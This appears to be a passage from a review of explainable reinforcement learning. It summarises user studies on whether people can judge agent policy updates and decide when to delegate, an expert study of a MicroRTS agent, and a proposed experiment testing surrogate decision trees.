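The best evidence on well-placed trust comes from *Assessing Policy Updates*, a 2025 study that did not use decision trees. Its 280 participants trained an agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then proposed the ready-made policy that agreed most with their corrections, but this policy was sometimes worse than the old one.

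One group only received a notice that the agent had changed, and the update took effect automatically. The other three groups saw the old and new agents side by side and could reject the update. They watched either the board on which they had given their corrections, a random board, or the board on which the two agents' scores differed most. The table compares the first and last of these groups:

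| Measure | Same board | Most different board |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates judged correctly on the original board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Harmful updates judged correctly over 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, out of 7 | 4.98 | 4.90 |
| Agent's skill compared with the participant's own, out of 7 | 3.13 | 3.64 |

Seeing the same board helped people judge what had changed there, but it often led them to accept updates that made the agent worse overall. Seeing the most different board made them much better at rejecting those updates. People were about equally satisfied in both cases, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the main result. The statistical tests of these choices appear to treat each round as a separate observation, even though each person took part in five rounds. The results may therefore be less certain than the tests suggest, but the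 gap for harmful updates is large.

At the end, participants chose whether to play one more round themselves or let the agent play it, and could earn a bonus based on the score. People who had seen the most different boards delegated most often. They delegated significantly more often than the random-board group (p = 0.02), but the differences from the same-board group (p = 0.068) and the group that got a notice (p = 0.078) were only marginal, even with one-sided tests.

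Whether people delegated to good agents is more informative. In the group that saw the most different boards, people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who didn't. The other groups showed no significant difference. This fits the idea that the demonstrations helped people recognise a good agent, although finding a significant difference in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ from each other.

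The study suggests that an engineer could use a tree describing where two versions of an agent disagree to choose which situations to show people. Participants never saw any rules, so the study doesn't show whether reading them would work as well as watching the agents. The method also chose the boards using a known scoring formula. Someone with only a log of states and actions would have no scores to compare, and a large change in behaviour isn't always important.

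### Feedback from experts

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, asked experts to examine an agent that plays MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game in which two players gather resources, produce units and fight. Their method replaces the raw game state with counts that domain experts proposed, such as the number of friendly ranged units or enemy barracks. It then uses sums of many regression trees to estimate how a change in one count affects another, and draws the results as a graph, which serves as the explanation instead of the trees.

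The study was exploratory and qualitative, and the feedback suggests that the experts found the tool useful for inspecting the agent's high-level strategy. This gives some support to describing a complicated game with a few strategic quantities, which a decision tree could also split on. The feedback is weak evidence that the experts understood the agent, because people can find a tool useful without predicting the agent any better. It also cannot show that the experts would trust the agent only where it plays well.

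### A test for surrogate trees

Bewley's 2024 thesis leaves a thorough user evaluation to future work. That evaluation would need to include situations where the tree and the agent disagree, because if they always agree, the results can't separate understanding the tree from understanding the agent. Suppose participants predict the agent's action in 20 states where the tree predicts it correctly and 20 where it doesn't. A person who follows the tree perfectly gets the first 20 right and the other 20 wrong, and scores 50%.

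To do better, participants would need some warning that a prediction is doubtful. TripleTree already stores two numbers that could serve as warnings: how many records each leaf contains and how mixed those records are. An experiment could show one group the predictions with these numbers, a second group only the predictions, and a third group recordings of the agent without a tree. If participants also bet money on each answer, the experimenters could check whether those who saw the warnings bet less when the tree was wrong. The same people could then supervise the agent and take over when they chose, which would show whether any improvement in their predictions led to fewer crashes.
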